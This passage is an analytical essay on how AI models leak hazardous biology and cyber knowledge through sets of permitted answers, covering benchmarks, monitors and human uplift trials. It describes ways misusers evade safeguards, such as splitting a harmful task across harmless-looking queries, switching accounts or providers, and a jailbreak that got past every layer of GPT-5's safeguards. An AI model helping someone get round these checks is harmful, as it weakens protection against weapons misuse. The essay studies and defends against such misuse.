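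Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006. The data holder adds a controlled amount of random noise, either to the records or to the answers, so that no single person's data noticeably changes the result. This caps the extra risk to each person, even when an outsider combines many answers. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety, from judging each output to limiting what a set of outputs reveals.

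The comparison with database privacy explains the problem convincingly but is less convincing as a guide to fixing it. A statistician studying a disease wants the average of thousands of records, and noise that hides one patient barely changes that average. In dual-use science, legitimate and malicious users often want the same fact, so noise hides it from both. A data holder can also count the questions put to a single database, but an AI developer may be unable to tell that one person is using several accounts, and cannot see what that person asks another company's model.

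### The test on a proxy for hazardous knowledge

For their experiment, Glukhov and colleagues needed questions with known correct answers that a model should withhold. They used a selection from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cyber security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants wrote the questions about facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. In the experiment, the permitted answers together raised the probability that a second model assigned to the withheld answer.

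This confirms that the effect can occur in real language models, but the withheld facts were mild. The specialists who built the benchmark did not consider its questions and answers explicitly dangerous, and the experiment treated them as forbidden because automated safety filters had flagged them. Li and colleagues also warn that, while a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps.

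The method failed on some questions because they asked for a fact that nobody could work out from other facts, so no set of smaller questions led to it. Such questions were more common in chemistry than in biology, which the researchers think may partly explain why the method did less well in chemistry. If this holds more widely, withholding a detail protects most when the detail has to come from an experiment or a reference work, and least when a competent reader could deduce it from principles that the policy allows the model to explain.

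Because a harmful capability requires knowledge of several components, Li and colleagues try to remove that knowledge from the model itself, a process called unlearning. A model without the knowledge can't leak it, however many questions it answers. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning could hurt defenders as much as attackers, particularly in cyber security, and suggest keeping an unrestricted version of the model for approved users. Glukhov and colleagues see promise in unlearning, but only if researchers can develop methods that guarantee a limit on how much of the knowledge remains.

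### What the theory takes for granted

To apply the framework, a developer needs a list of forbidden questions and, for each one, the set of answers that count as forbidden. Those answers are easy to list for a multiple-choice test. For a real weapon or piece of malicious software, nobody can list every text that conveys the dangerous content, because it can be worded in so many ways. The list of questions would also omit dangers that nobody has thought of. Each question added to the list can lower the limit on usefulness but never raise it.

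The developer also has to estimate what readers believe before they ask. An answer that doubles the odds leaks 0.19 to someone who starts at 25%, but only 0.01 to a novice at 1% and 0.02 to a specialist at 95%. This fits the guess that partial answers most help people with some training, but the pattern follows from the formula and isn't evidence about real people. A developer who plans for the worst case doesn't need to know who is asking, but then has to restrict every user's answers as much as the most dangerous reader's.

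The choice of starting belief also determines whether the leak reflects uplift. Glukhov and colleagues measure the reader's gain relative to their belief before the conversation, not relative to what they could have learned from public sources. If the reader in the first example could have reached 80% with a textbook, the five answers add only the rise from 80% to 91%, a leak of 0.12 instead of 1.19. The formula can account for this if the developer sets the starting belief to what the reader would believe after a good search.

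The theorem also assumes that all the questions are fixed in advance, while a real person can use each answer to choose the next question and follow up whatever looks promising. However, real readers may do worse than the theory allows, because the formula assumes that they notice every clue, remember it and weigh it correctly. Tests that gather a model's help over many conversations can show how far actual performance falls short of this ideal.

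The largest assumption is that knowledge amounts to ability. The leak measures how strongly someone believes the right answer, but being 91% sure which of four options is correct is very different from being able to carry out a procedure that depends on practical skill.

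## Tests of help gathered over many conversations, and monitoring as a reply

A developer can try to stop people from accumulating permitted answers by monitoring their requests, but it has to see enough requests to recognise the pattern. Only someone who knew about all the visits could have suspected the burglar who asked several locksmiths one harmless question each. OpenAI similarly says of ChatGPT in *Our commitment to community safety* that some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or over several.

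### Who can see the pattern

How many of the requests anyone can see depends on where they were made. The provider (the company that runs the model) has access to more of them than the model does, but not to all of them.

| Where the requests are | What that includes | Who can see all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | A message and the reply to it | The model, and any filter that checks the reply |
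| One session | All the turns in a conversation | The model, and a monitor that reads whole conversations |
| One account | All of a customer's sessions | The provider, if it keeps records or carries notes forward |
| Several accounts or providers | Everything one person has asked | Usually only that person |

A model normally has no access to a user's earlier sessions, so it cannot detect a purpose spread over ten conversations, even if it assesses each reply carefully.

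Monitoring is harder when many people reach a model through another company's app, because all their requests may arrive under that company's account. The provider then sees many users' requests mixed together, while the company that runs the app knows who sent each one but may not be looking for misuse. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to their requests so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

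### A test built to isolate uplift

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test of help gathered over many conversations. A weak model with no restrictions stands in for the wrongdoer. It has to answer a harmful question and may consult a strong model that has safeguards. The researchers define uplift as the weak model's score with this help minus its score alone.

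Every question must be one that weak models get wrong, strong models with safety training refuse, and helpful-only models can answer. If the weak model already knew the answer, a correct reply would not be evidence that the strong model had helped. If the strong model did not refuse, the wrongdoer could ask it directly and would not need to gather permitted answers. If even a helpful-only model failed, a low score might mean that the question was too hard, not that the safeguards had worked.

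Existing tests rarely meet the second condition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, which Glukhov and colleagues drew on for their experiment, without refusing. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, then filtered the results. Three permissive models agreed on an answer to 4,042 biology questions, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 of the refused questions were also too hard for the weak models, and these went into the final set. The researchers made 15 cyber security questions in the same way, but none about chemistry.

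The strong models' permitted answers raised the weak model's score well above what it managed alone, by more in biology than in cyber security.

That result rests on only 50 biology questions. If a model scores 50%, the choice of questions alone leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The answers treated as correct are the ones that the three permissive models agreed on, so a mistake they shared would count as correct. The questions are also multiple choice, and answering them is much easier than producing a working plan. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, but they call it an imperfect substitute.

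The test also covers only full answers to questions that look harmless, so it does not measure how much more someone could gather from the partial answers that safe completion gives to questions that look risky.

### When the second model has no restrictions

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a weaker, less restricted model can supply what a safer model withholds. Such models are easy to obtain because some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. Brown and colleagues cite research showing that modest further training can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. When someone runs one of these models at home, no provider sees the requests, and there is no account to close.

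The second model in these experiments was weak in 2024 and 2025, but open-weight models had become much more capable by 2026. In the biomedical test by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, gave detailed or fuller answers to about half the prompts. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that open-weight models have trailed proprietary ones by at least six months, and say that the gap is closing. If a gap remains, withholding a detail from the best proprietary model's answers may delay access to it but not prevent access permanently.

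The effect of this on the leak from partial answers is easy to misread. The figures below are invented and show a person's chance of completing a difficult task.

| Best open-weight model | Chance with that model alone | Chance with partial answers from a stronger model too | Uplift from the partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Middling | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Strong | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

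A weak open-weight model cannot do much with a general hint. A middling one may be able to fill in what the hint leaves out, which makes the hint more valuable, while a strong one hardly needs it. Partial answers leak as little to a person with a strong model as to a person with a weak one, but the person with the strong model is far more likely to succeed. A small leak in 2026 could therefore mean that the developer has set good limits on what its model answers, or that people can already get the detail elsewhere.

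A proprietary model may still help an attacker more than an equally capable open-weight model. Brown and colleagues note that a provider may run its model far faster than an attacker could on their own computers, and may have connected it to useful tools or private data. These advantages matter more for long tasks, such as software work, than for someone who wants one missing fact.

### Judging a user's record

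Since single requests reveal little, Brown and colleagues also tested defences that judge a user's whole record. Their system scores how suspicious each request is and keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. A model then reviews these together and labels the user harmful or harmless. The provider refuses further requests from users labelled harmful.

The results are AUC scores, which measure the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Llama Guard 3 is a small safety classifier and Llama 3 70B is a larger general model, both from Meta.

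| Detector | Judging single requests | Judging a user's record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3, after extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

As released, Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than chance on single requests from a task split into pieces. It did better on jailbreaks, scoring 0.71, and the extra training raised that score to 0.89. Attempts to force a forbidden answer are easier to detect from their wording than requests for permitted answers. The record helped the larger model most, which suggests that part of the difficulty is understanding how the requests fit together.

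The conditions favoured the defender in one respect, because the extra training used a fifth of the examples that the researchers had generated for the test, and a real attacker's requests might look different. The honest users were also simulated, with requests derived from WMDP questions that strong models answer freely. Most real users don't ask about such topics and would be easier to clear, but a working virologist's history of requests could look more suspicious than any of the simulated ones. Even in this setting, an attacker who adapted to the defence could significantly increase false alarms for every detector.

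### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI's main monitor for biology, chemistry and cyber security works in two steps. A fast classifier picks out conversations on these subjects. A slower reasoning model then assigns a reply to a threat category, if one applies, and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until another check has finished.

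OpenAI published error rates for the biology version of this monitor with GPT-5 in August 2025. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Part of the monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Find conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous content in a set of difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

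The reasoning monitor missed about one dangerous case in six, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. It also accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous cases. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor for Astra performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

These figures measure how well the monitor recognises a dangerous exchange, not a collection of safe ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorted biology content into weaponisation, high-risk dual-use content and low-risk dual-use content. The low-risk category consists of general explanations and conceptual overviews that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work. The monitor was meant to separate the first two categories from other biology content, so it lets high-level answers through by design, even when a user has already received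 many of them.

Any defence against accumulation therefore has to come from how OpenAI handles accounts. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand, then monitor it more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or suspend it. In biology, its example of a trigger is repeated attempts to cross the policy boundary and get actionable help. Someone who never crosses the boundary would not set off that trigger, although OpenAI says it may also act on signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation in dual-use requests.

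Account enforcement is better suited to catching people who try to break the rules than people who collect permitted answers, because rule-breakers usually fail many times first, and those failures can give them away. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5's safeguards, it found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI, which was fixing the flaw when it published the results, said that developing the attack in ordinary use would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban.

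OpenAI judged in 2025 that the risk from combining harmless biology answers across sessions was low, because novices in a test of its safeguards had gained no significant uplift. But novices are probably not the people partial answers help most. In cyber security, OpenAI takes fragmented requests seriously and lists them in its threat model for Astra.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes a way to carry warnings between conversations. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, that ChatGPT can take into account later. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 52% could describe a rise from 20% to about 30% or from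 60% to about 91%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistaken note could still affect how ChatGPT treats someone.

As OpenAI described it in May 2026, the system covered only self-harm and harm to others. The company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cyber security. These would be harder to design, because a threat of violence is itself a warning sign, while a series of good biology questions may only show that the user is studying biology. Someone would have to decide which combinations of permitted answers are too much to give one person, and a student covering a whole syllabus in a term could easily exceed any limit strict enough to be useful.

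Anthropic likewise says it looks across requests because some attacks are not visible in any single one. It applied this monitoring to its most capable class of models, sold as Mythos 5 and, with extra safeguards for biology and cyber security, as Fable 5. This required keeping customers' conversations for a time, which caused a dispute with businesses.

### False alarms when harmful users are rare

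Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model about biology in a month and 20 of them are planning serious harm. A monitor that reads every user's record flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That gives 18 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged user in 500 is dangerous, even though the monitor classifies 99% of people correctly.

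If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flagged account, checking them all takes about 2,500 hours a month, or full-time work for about 16 people. The company could raise the threshold for a flag. If that reduced false alarms to one honest user in 10,000 but caught only half of the harmful users, reviewers would have about 110 accounts to check, and 10 of them would belong to harmful users. The work would be manageable, but the other 10 harmful users would go unnoticed.

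The detectors in the benchmark probably catch well under the 90% of harmful users assumed in this example. If the suspicion scores of harmful and honest users followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of harmful users, or 4 of the 20 in the example, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The actual share could differ, because AUC alone does not determine how many harmful users a detector catches at a given rate of false alarms.

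The rarity of dangerous conversations also limits what outsiders can learn from OpenAI's precision figure, which comes from a test set with many dangerous or borderline cases. Such cases are much rarer in ordinary traffic, which would make a larger share of the flags false, but most harmless conversations there are also much easier to recognise, which would make that share smaller. The published figure does not show which effect is larger.

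Virologists, toxicologists and people who test computer defences would receive far more than their share of the false alarms, because their legitimate work most resembles harmful work. A ban is a severe response to evidence this weak. A milder response, such as asking for proof of identity or switching the account to a stricter setting, does less damage when the monitor is wrong. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and says it has expanded trusted access partly for defenders whom its systems flag by mistake.

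### Changed accounts and several providers

A provider that judges users by their record has to know which requests come from the same person, and a user who changes accounts breaks that record. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that changing accounts takes time and money, that payment checks make it harder, and that frequent changes may look unusual. They also cite Anthropic's account bans during a 2025 espionage campaign as a sign that such action can disrupt a real operation. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that it had measures against one person misusing the model through several accounts, and that it might require payment or identity information from developers.

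Stronger identity checks would make the records more reliable, but they would also end anonymous use of the best models and exclude honest people who lack the right documents or a bank card.

Identity checks don't help when a person uses several companies' models, since each company holds only part of the record. The companies could warn each other about suspicious users. In the example above, though, more than 99% of those warnings would be about innocent people, who could then lose access to several services because of one company's mistake.

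### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes their requests and replies straight away. Hospitals, banks and law firms may need this to protect their own clients, but it also removes the record a provider would use to notice a pattern across requests. With GPT-5, OpenAI screened these customers' output for dangerous biology and chemistry without keeping it. Such screening can catch a single dangerous reply, but comparing today's request with last week's requires keeping some record of last week's.

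Anthropic at first required 30 days' retention for all traffic to these models, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The requirement overrode existing agreements, and customers could not opt out. Anthropic said that it would not use the data for training, would log every time a person looked at it and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Microsoft and other companies restricted their staff's use of the models, and Anthropic reversed the policy within three months, as CX Today reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's help page still describes retention for some organisations that otherwise have zero-retention agreements.

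OpenAI is trying to detect patterns without keeping the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. The system looks for signs of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. This would keep OpenAI's employees from reading a hospital's questions, but software still has to process them, so customers must trust that software and whoever controls what it looks for. A narrow signal also gives reviewers less evidence when a customer disputes a flag.

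How long a provider keeps its records also matters. In its GPT-5 threat model, OpenAI expected a person seeking to cause severe biological harm to need weeks or months of persistent questions. That gives a provider time to notice, but a 30-day record may cover only part of such a project. After deleting the conversations, a provider could keep a brief note or a risk score, which would reveal less about each customer than the full text. But a mistaken note about an honest scientist would also last longer, and the scientist might not know it exists.

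## Trials that measure what people can do with a model's help

Trials with people can show whether a model's answers make someone more capable, which a provider could not learn even from a complete record of that person's questions. In trials from 2025 and 2026, novices with a model wrote better plans and answered far more biology questions correctly. In a real laboratory, though, they finished the work no more often than novices who had only the internet. Most participants could get full answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about partial answers.

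### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept the steps separate and used a virus that does not cause disease.

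Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The head counts below are calculated from the published rates and ratios.

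| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With models (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 59 | 63 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 |
| Producing the virus | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (51 of 64 with models, 40 of 64 without). But Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one favourable result could easily be luck.

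### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks. With one more success, the model group would have practically matched the other group, and with two more it would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. They planned the trial to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% without models to 40.4% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that, over eight weeks, mid-2025 models did not give novices the large boost that forecasters expected.

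The trial is poor evidence against a smaller boost. If models doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or nearly 60 more successes for every thousand people who attempted the work. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect such an effect only 36% of the time.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get more out of the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people can do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28% can do it with an AI model, with a range from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for deciding what the next trial should look for than as a finding.

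People with models did better more consistently on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and people with models reached 21 of them at a higher rate than people without them. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Someone with a harmful project could keep working after the trial's eight weeks, so getting further in that time could eventually help them finish.

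Other features of the trial probably made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. Nobody had to buy materials or equip a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than real cloning work. However, the models are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

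### How much of this applies to partial answers

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Unlike helpful-only models, these models could still refuse because of their own training. But the tasks were harmless and resembled ordinary coursework, so participants probably received full answers most of the time. GPT-5, the first OpenAI model trained for safe completion, became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended.

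If partial answers help no more than full ones, the upper limit of about 7 percentage points applies to them too, at least for novices with mid-2025 models. That assumption may not hold. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. A general answer that sent them to a supplier's manual might have helped them more than a specific but wrong one.

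Participants' own accounts also suggest that they did not get all the help the models could have given. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

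### Larger gains on a computer

Models made much more difference in a trial that needed no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and design problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without models.

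Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

One of the sets was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio created to measure knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is counted as correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones.

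This strict scoring makes gaps look larger than they are. A person who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets a whole six-statement question right only about 22% of the time. The last column applies the same reasoning to each group, assuming six statements per question and an equal, independent chance of judging each statement correctly.

| Group | Questions fully right | Implied accuracy per statement |
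|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 61% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 81% |
| Specialists without AI | 22.2% | 78% |

On these assumptions, novices still improved a lot, from somewhat better than a coin toss to about the level of a specialist. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the specialists only 15 to 30, so the last two rows are not a fair comparison.

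The gain disappeared in a long virology design task, where people with models scored 53% and people without them 58%. Both groups had received the published paper that the task was based on before they started, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left little for the models to add. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right material, and a high-level answer can lead people to that material by naming a method. But the evidence for this is weak, because only 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

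### What helped, and whether safeguards got in the way

Participants chose conceptual explanation as the most useful kind of help in 35% of responses, finding information in 25%, and detecting errors in only 12%. Safe completion still allows a good deal of conceptual explanation, so if the participants were right, a partial answer keeps much of what made the models useful.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' automated analysis of the participants' notes found that corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common with models, while participants' own explanations were about as common as without them. The researchers suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanation does. If so, a policy against troubleshooting would remove more of the help than the participants' opinions imply. However, the 37-point estimate is very imprecise, with an interval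 from 6 to 67 points, so it is unclear from the notes which kind of help mattered more.

Unlike Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that safeguards had hindered people. They report that 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because participants who never met a refusal would also have given no indication of difficulty, and many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory work that a policy might allow a model to answer in full. The automated analysis also reported model refusals in the notes of 22% of participants assigned to work without models, which suggests that it made mistakes.

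The researchers also say that a plausible but misleading answer often prevents misuse better than a refusal, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They did not assign anyone to receive misleading answers, so this is an observation and not a measured effect. A developer that gave such answers would also mislead every honest student who asked the same question.

### Anthropic's planning trials

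Developers' own trials have mostly tested written planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the evidence then available that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. Hong and colleagues list two studies from early that year, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, among the human studies that tested written planning and looking up information, not laboratory work. Both studies predate the models that Anthropic began testing in 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models.

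Anthropic compares people who use its models with people who have only the internet, which it regards as the most easily accessible alternative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of Anthropic's 2025 trials. Groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

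People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. This is Anthropic's summary of the result, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. With groups of 8 to 10, one or two unusually capable people could shift an average noticeably, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

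Higher scores did not mean that the plans would work. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that its testers saw substantially greater risk in parts of the process, but that both Claude 4 models made critical errors that would have stopped many actors.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4 without human users on 33 questions about biological weapons, using the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had beaten specialists on 27 questions. It beat them on 17, although Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models often did worse than the models alone, so a test like this may overstate what a novice could achieve.

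To judge how much Opus 4 could help people who already have expertise, Anthropic relied on one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days questioning helpful-only versions, which have no safety training. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place but thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree. Helpful-only versions can also understate what a model can do. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the finished models scored higher than the helpful-only versions.

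Scores have continued to rise. In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol, some with help from Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that the control group scored 0.27 on average, while people using a version of the model that could carry out tasks itself scored 0.68. People helped by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people helped by the earlier Opus 4.6.

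A protocol with four critical failures still does not work, but its author has fewer mistakes left to find. A written exercise cannot show whether the author could find them by trial and error. The fewer mistakes remain, the more likely a general remark would be enough to fix them.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic no longer waits for novice trials to show this danger, and its assessments now concentrate on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers want more trials with people. Anthropic's assumption is about people who get a model's full help, so it does not show how much novices gain from the answers the safeguards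 allow.

### Cyber security and the missing group

The cyber security trials that are easy to find concern defence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) reports trials in which 34 people looked for fraudulent emails and 24 looked for intrusions in a computer network. With a model's help, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They relied on the model more for more complex tasks.

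This shows that a model can help non-experts in a technical field, but spotting an attack is a different skill from carrying one out. Published trials of how much a model helps novices attack a computer system are much harder to find, even though researchers could run them safely on isolated machines. None of the trials discussed here tested chemistry either.

The next table sets out what kind of answers people could get in each of the four trials with a known design.

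| Trial | Task | Answers available to people with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Probably full, because the tasks were harmless and classifiers were off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology on a computer | A mixture, with safeguards on |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written plan | Full, with safeguards removed |
| Tariq and colleagues | Detecting attacks | Probably full, because the work was defensive |

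None of these trials had a group that received only partial answers, so none compared partial answers with both refusals and full answers. The internet-only groups roughly show what refusals would do, because someone whose questions are all refused has only the internet to use.

The trial closest to a test of partial answers is the test of GPT-5's safeguards that OpenAI cited in 2025, in which novices gained no significant uplift. It is more relevant than a trial with the safeguards removed, but GPT-5's safeguards include refusals and blocked replies as well as partial answers, so the result does not show what the partial answers contributed.

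### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells by sight. If making a weapon depends on such skill, an AI that communicates in text can provide only part of what a person needs.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, on problems of expertise and organisation in weapons programmes, makes a well-known case that tacit knowledge is an important barrier. Kathleen Vogel, who sat on the advisory board for the trial by Hong and colleagues, also considers it a strong barrier. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposing side in their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

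Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tacit knowledge. Li and colleagues include the knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments, which a mentor can explain once something has gone wrong. On that definition, a model can supply some tacit knowledge, and researchers can test for it with written questions. Dexterity is different because people don't acquire it by reading about a movement.

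People who think the barrier is weakening often cite the VCT. Specialists average 22.1% on it, and all the Claude models that Anthropic reported on in May 2025 scored higher. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% (*Section 2*). Anthropic called the test saturated because its models had outscored specialists, while Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* names it as an exception to saturation because models were still far from a perfect score.

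In the VCT's questions, however, a specialist has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right terms, which a novice would have to do alone in practice. Hong and colleagues make a similar point, adding that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This may be one reason why models that beat virologists on a written test helped people so little in the laboratory.

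The laboratory trial does not clearly favour either side. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor. Yet 42 of the 76 people with only the internet managed it, which suggests that videos can replace some of that teaching. Far fewer people assembled DNA successfully, a task that depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. Those choices can be written down, but the models often got them wrong. For these novices, then, tacit skills were less of an obstacle than expected, and explicit knowledge was a serious one. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes could provide much of that knowledge without teaching anyone a manual skill.

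Sceptics can reply that only 9 of 153 people completed all three core tasks, and that they worked in a laboratory somebody else had equipped. Obtaining materials and equipment might be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues answer that automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make this easier, and that some knowledge helps people work around equipment shortages. They add that knowing about more dangerous threats increases expected harm even if the other obstacles remain.

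### What each view implies for an answer

If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, general advice does little for a novice, who could not carry out the method even with a full protocol. The main concern is people who already have laboratory skills, who may lack only a hint about which approach to take. Troubleshooting in text would help only as far as the user could describe the fault and carry out the fix. A developer who held this view could reasonably explain more to the general public, and would gain more from checking on users with professional training than from making every answer vaguer.

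If the barrier is weak, troubleshooting help needs the strictest limits, because it comes closest to replacing a mentor. A novice who can ask what went wrong after every failed attempt may need very little skill at the start. General advice also becomes more dangerous, because someone who learns which method to use can pick up the technique from videos and get help with mistakes from a less restricted model.

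OpenAI's threat model, in which an attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting, fits the second view better. But a general list of common causes of failure can count as an overview under OpenAI's policy. A novice may find such a list too long to work through, while someone with a year of laboratory training could perhaps rule out most of it in an afternoon. None of these trials tested partial answers on people with that much training.

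## Past cases of publishing a result and withholding the method

Governments, journals and courts have also had to decide, in fields other than AI, whether to release a dangerous result without the method behind it. Some of the best-known disputes are about a flu virus and nuclear weapons.

### The bird flu papers

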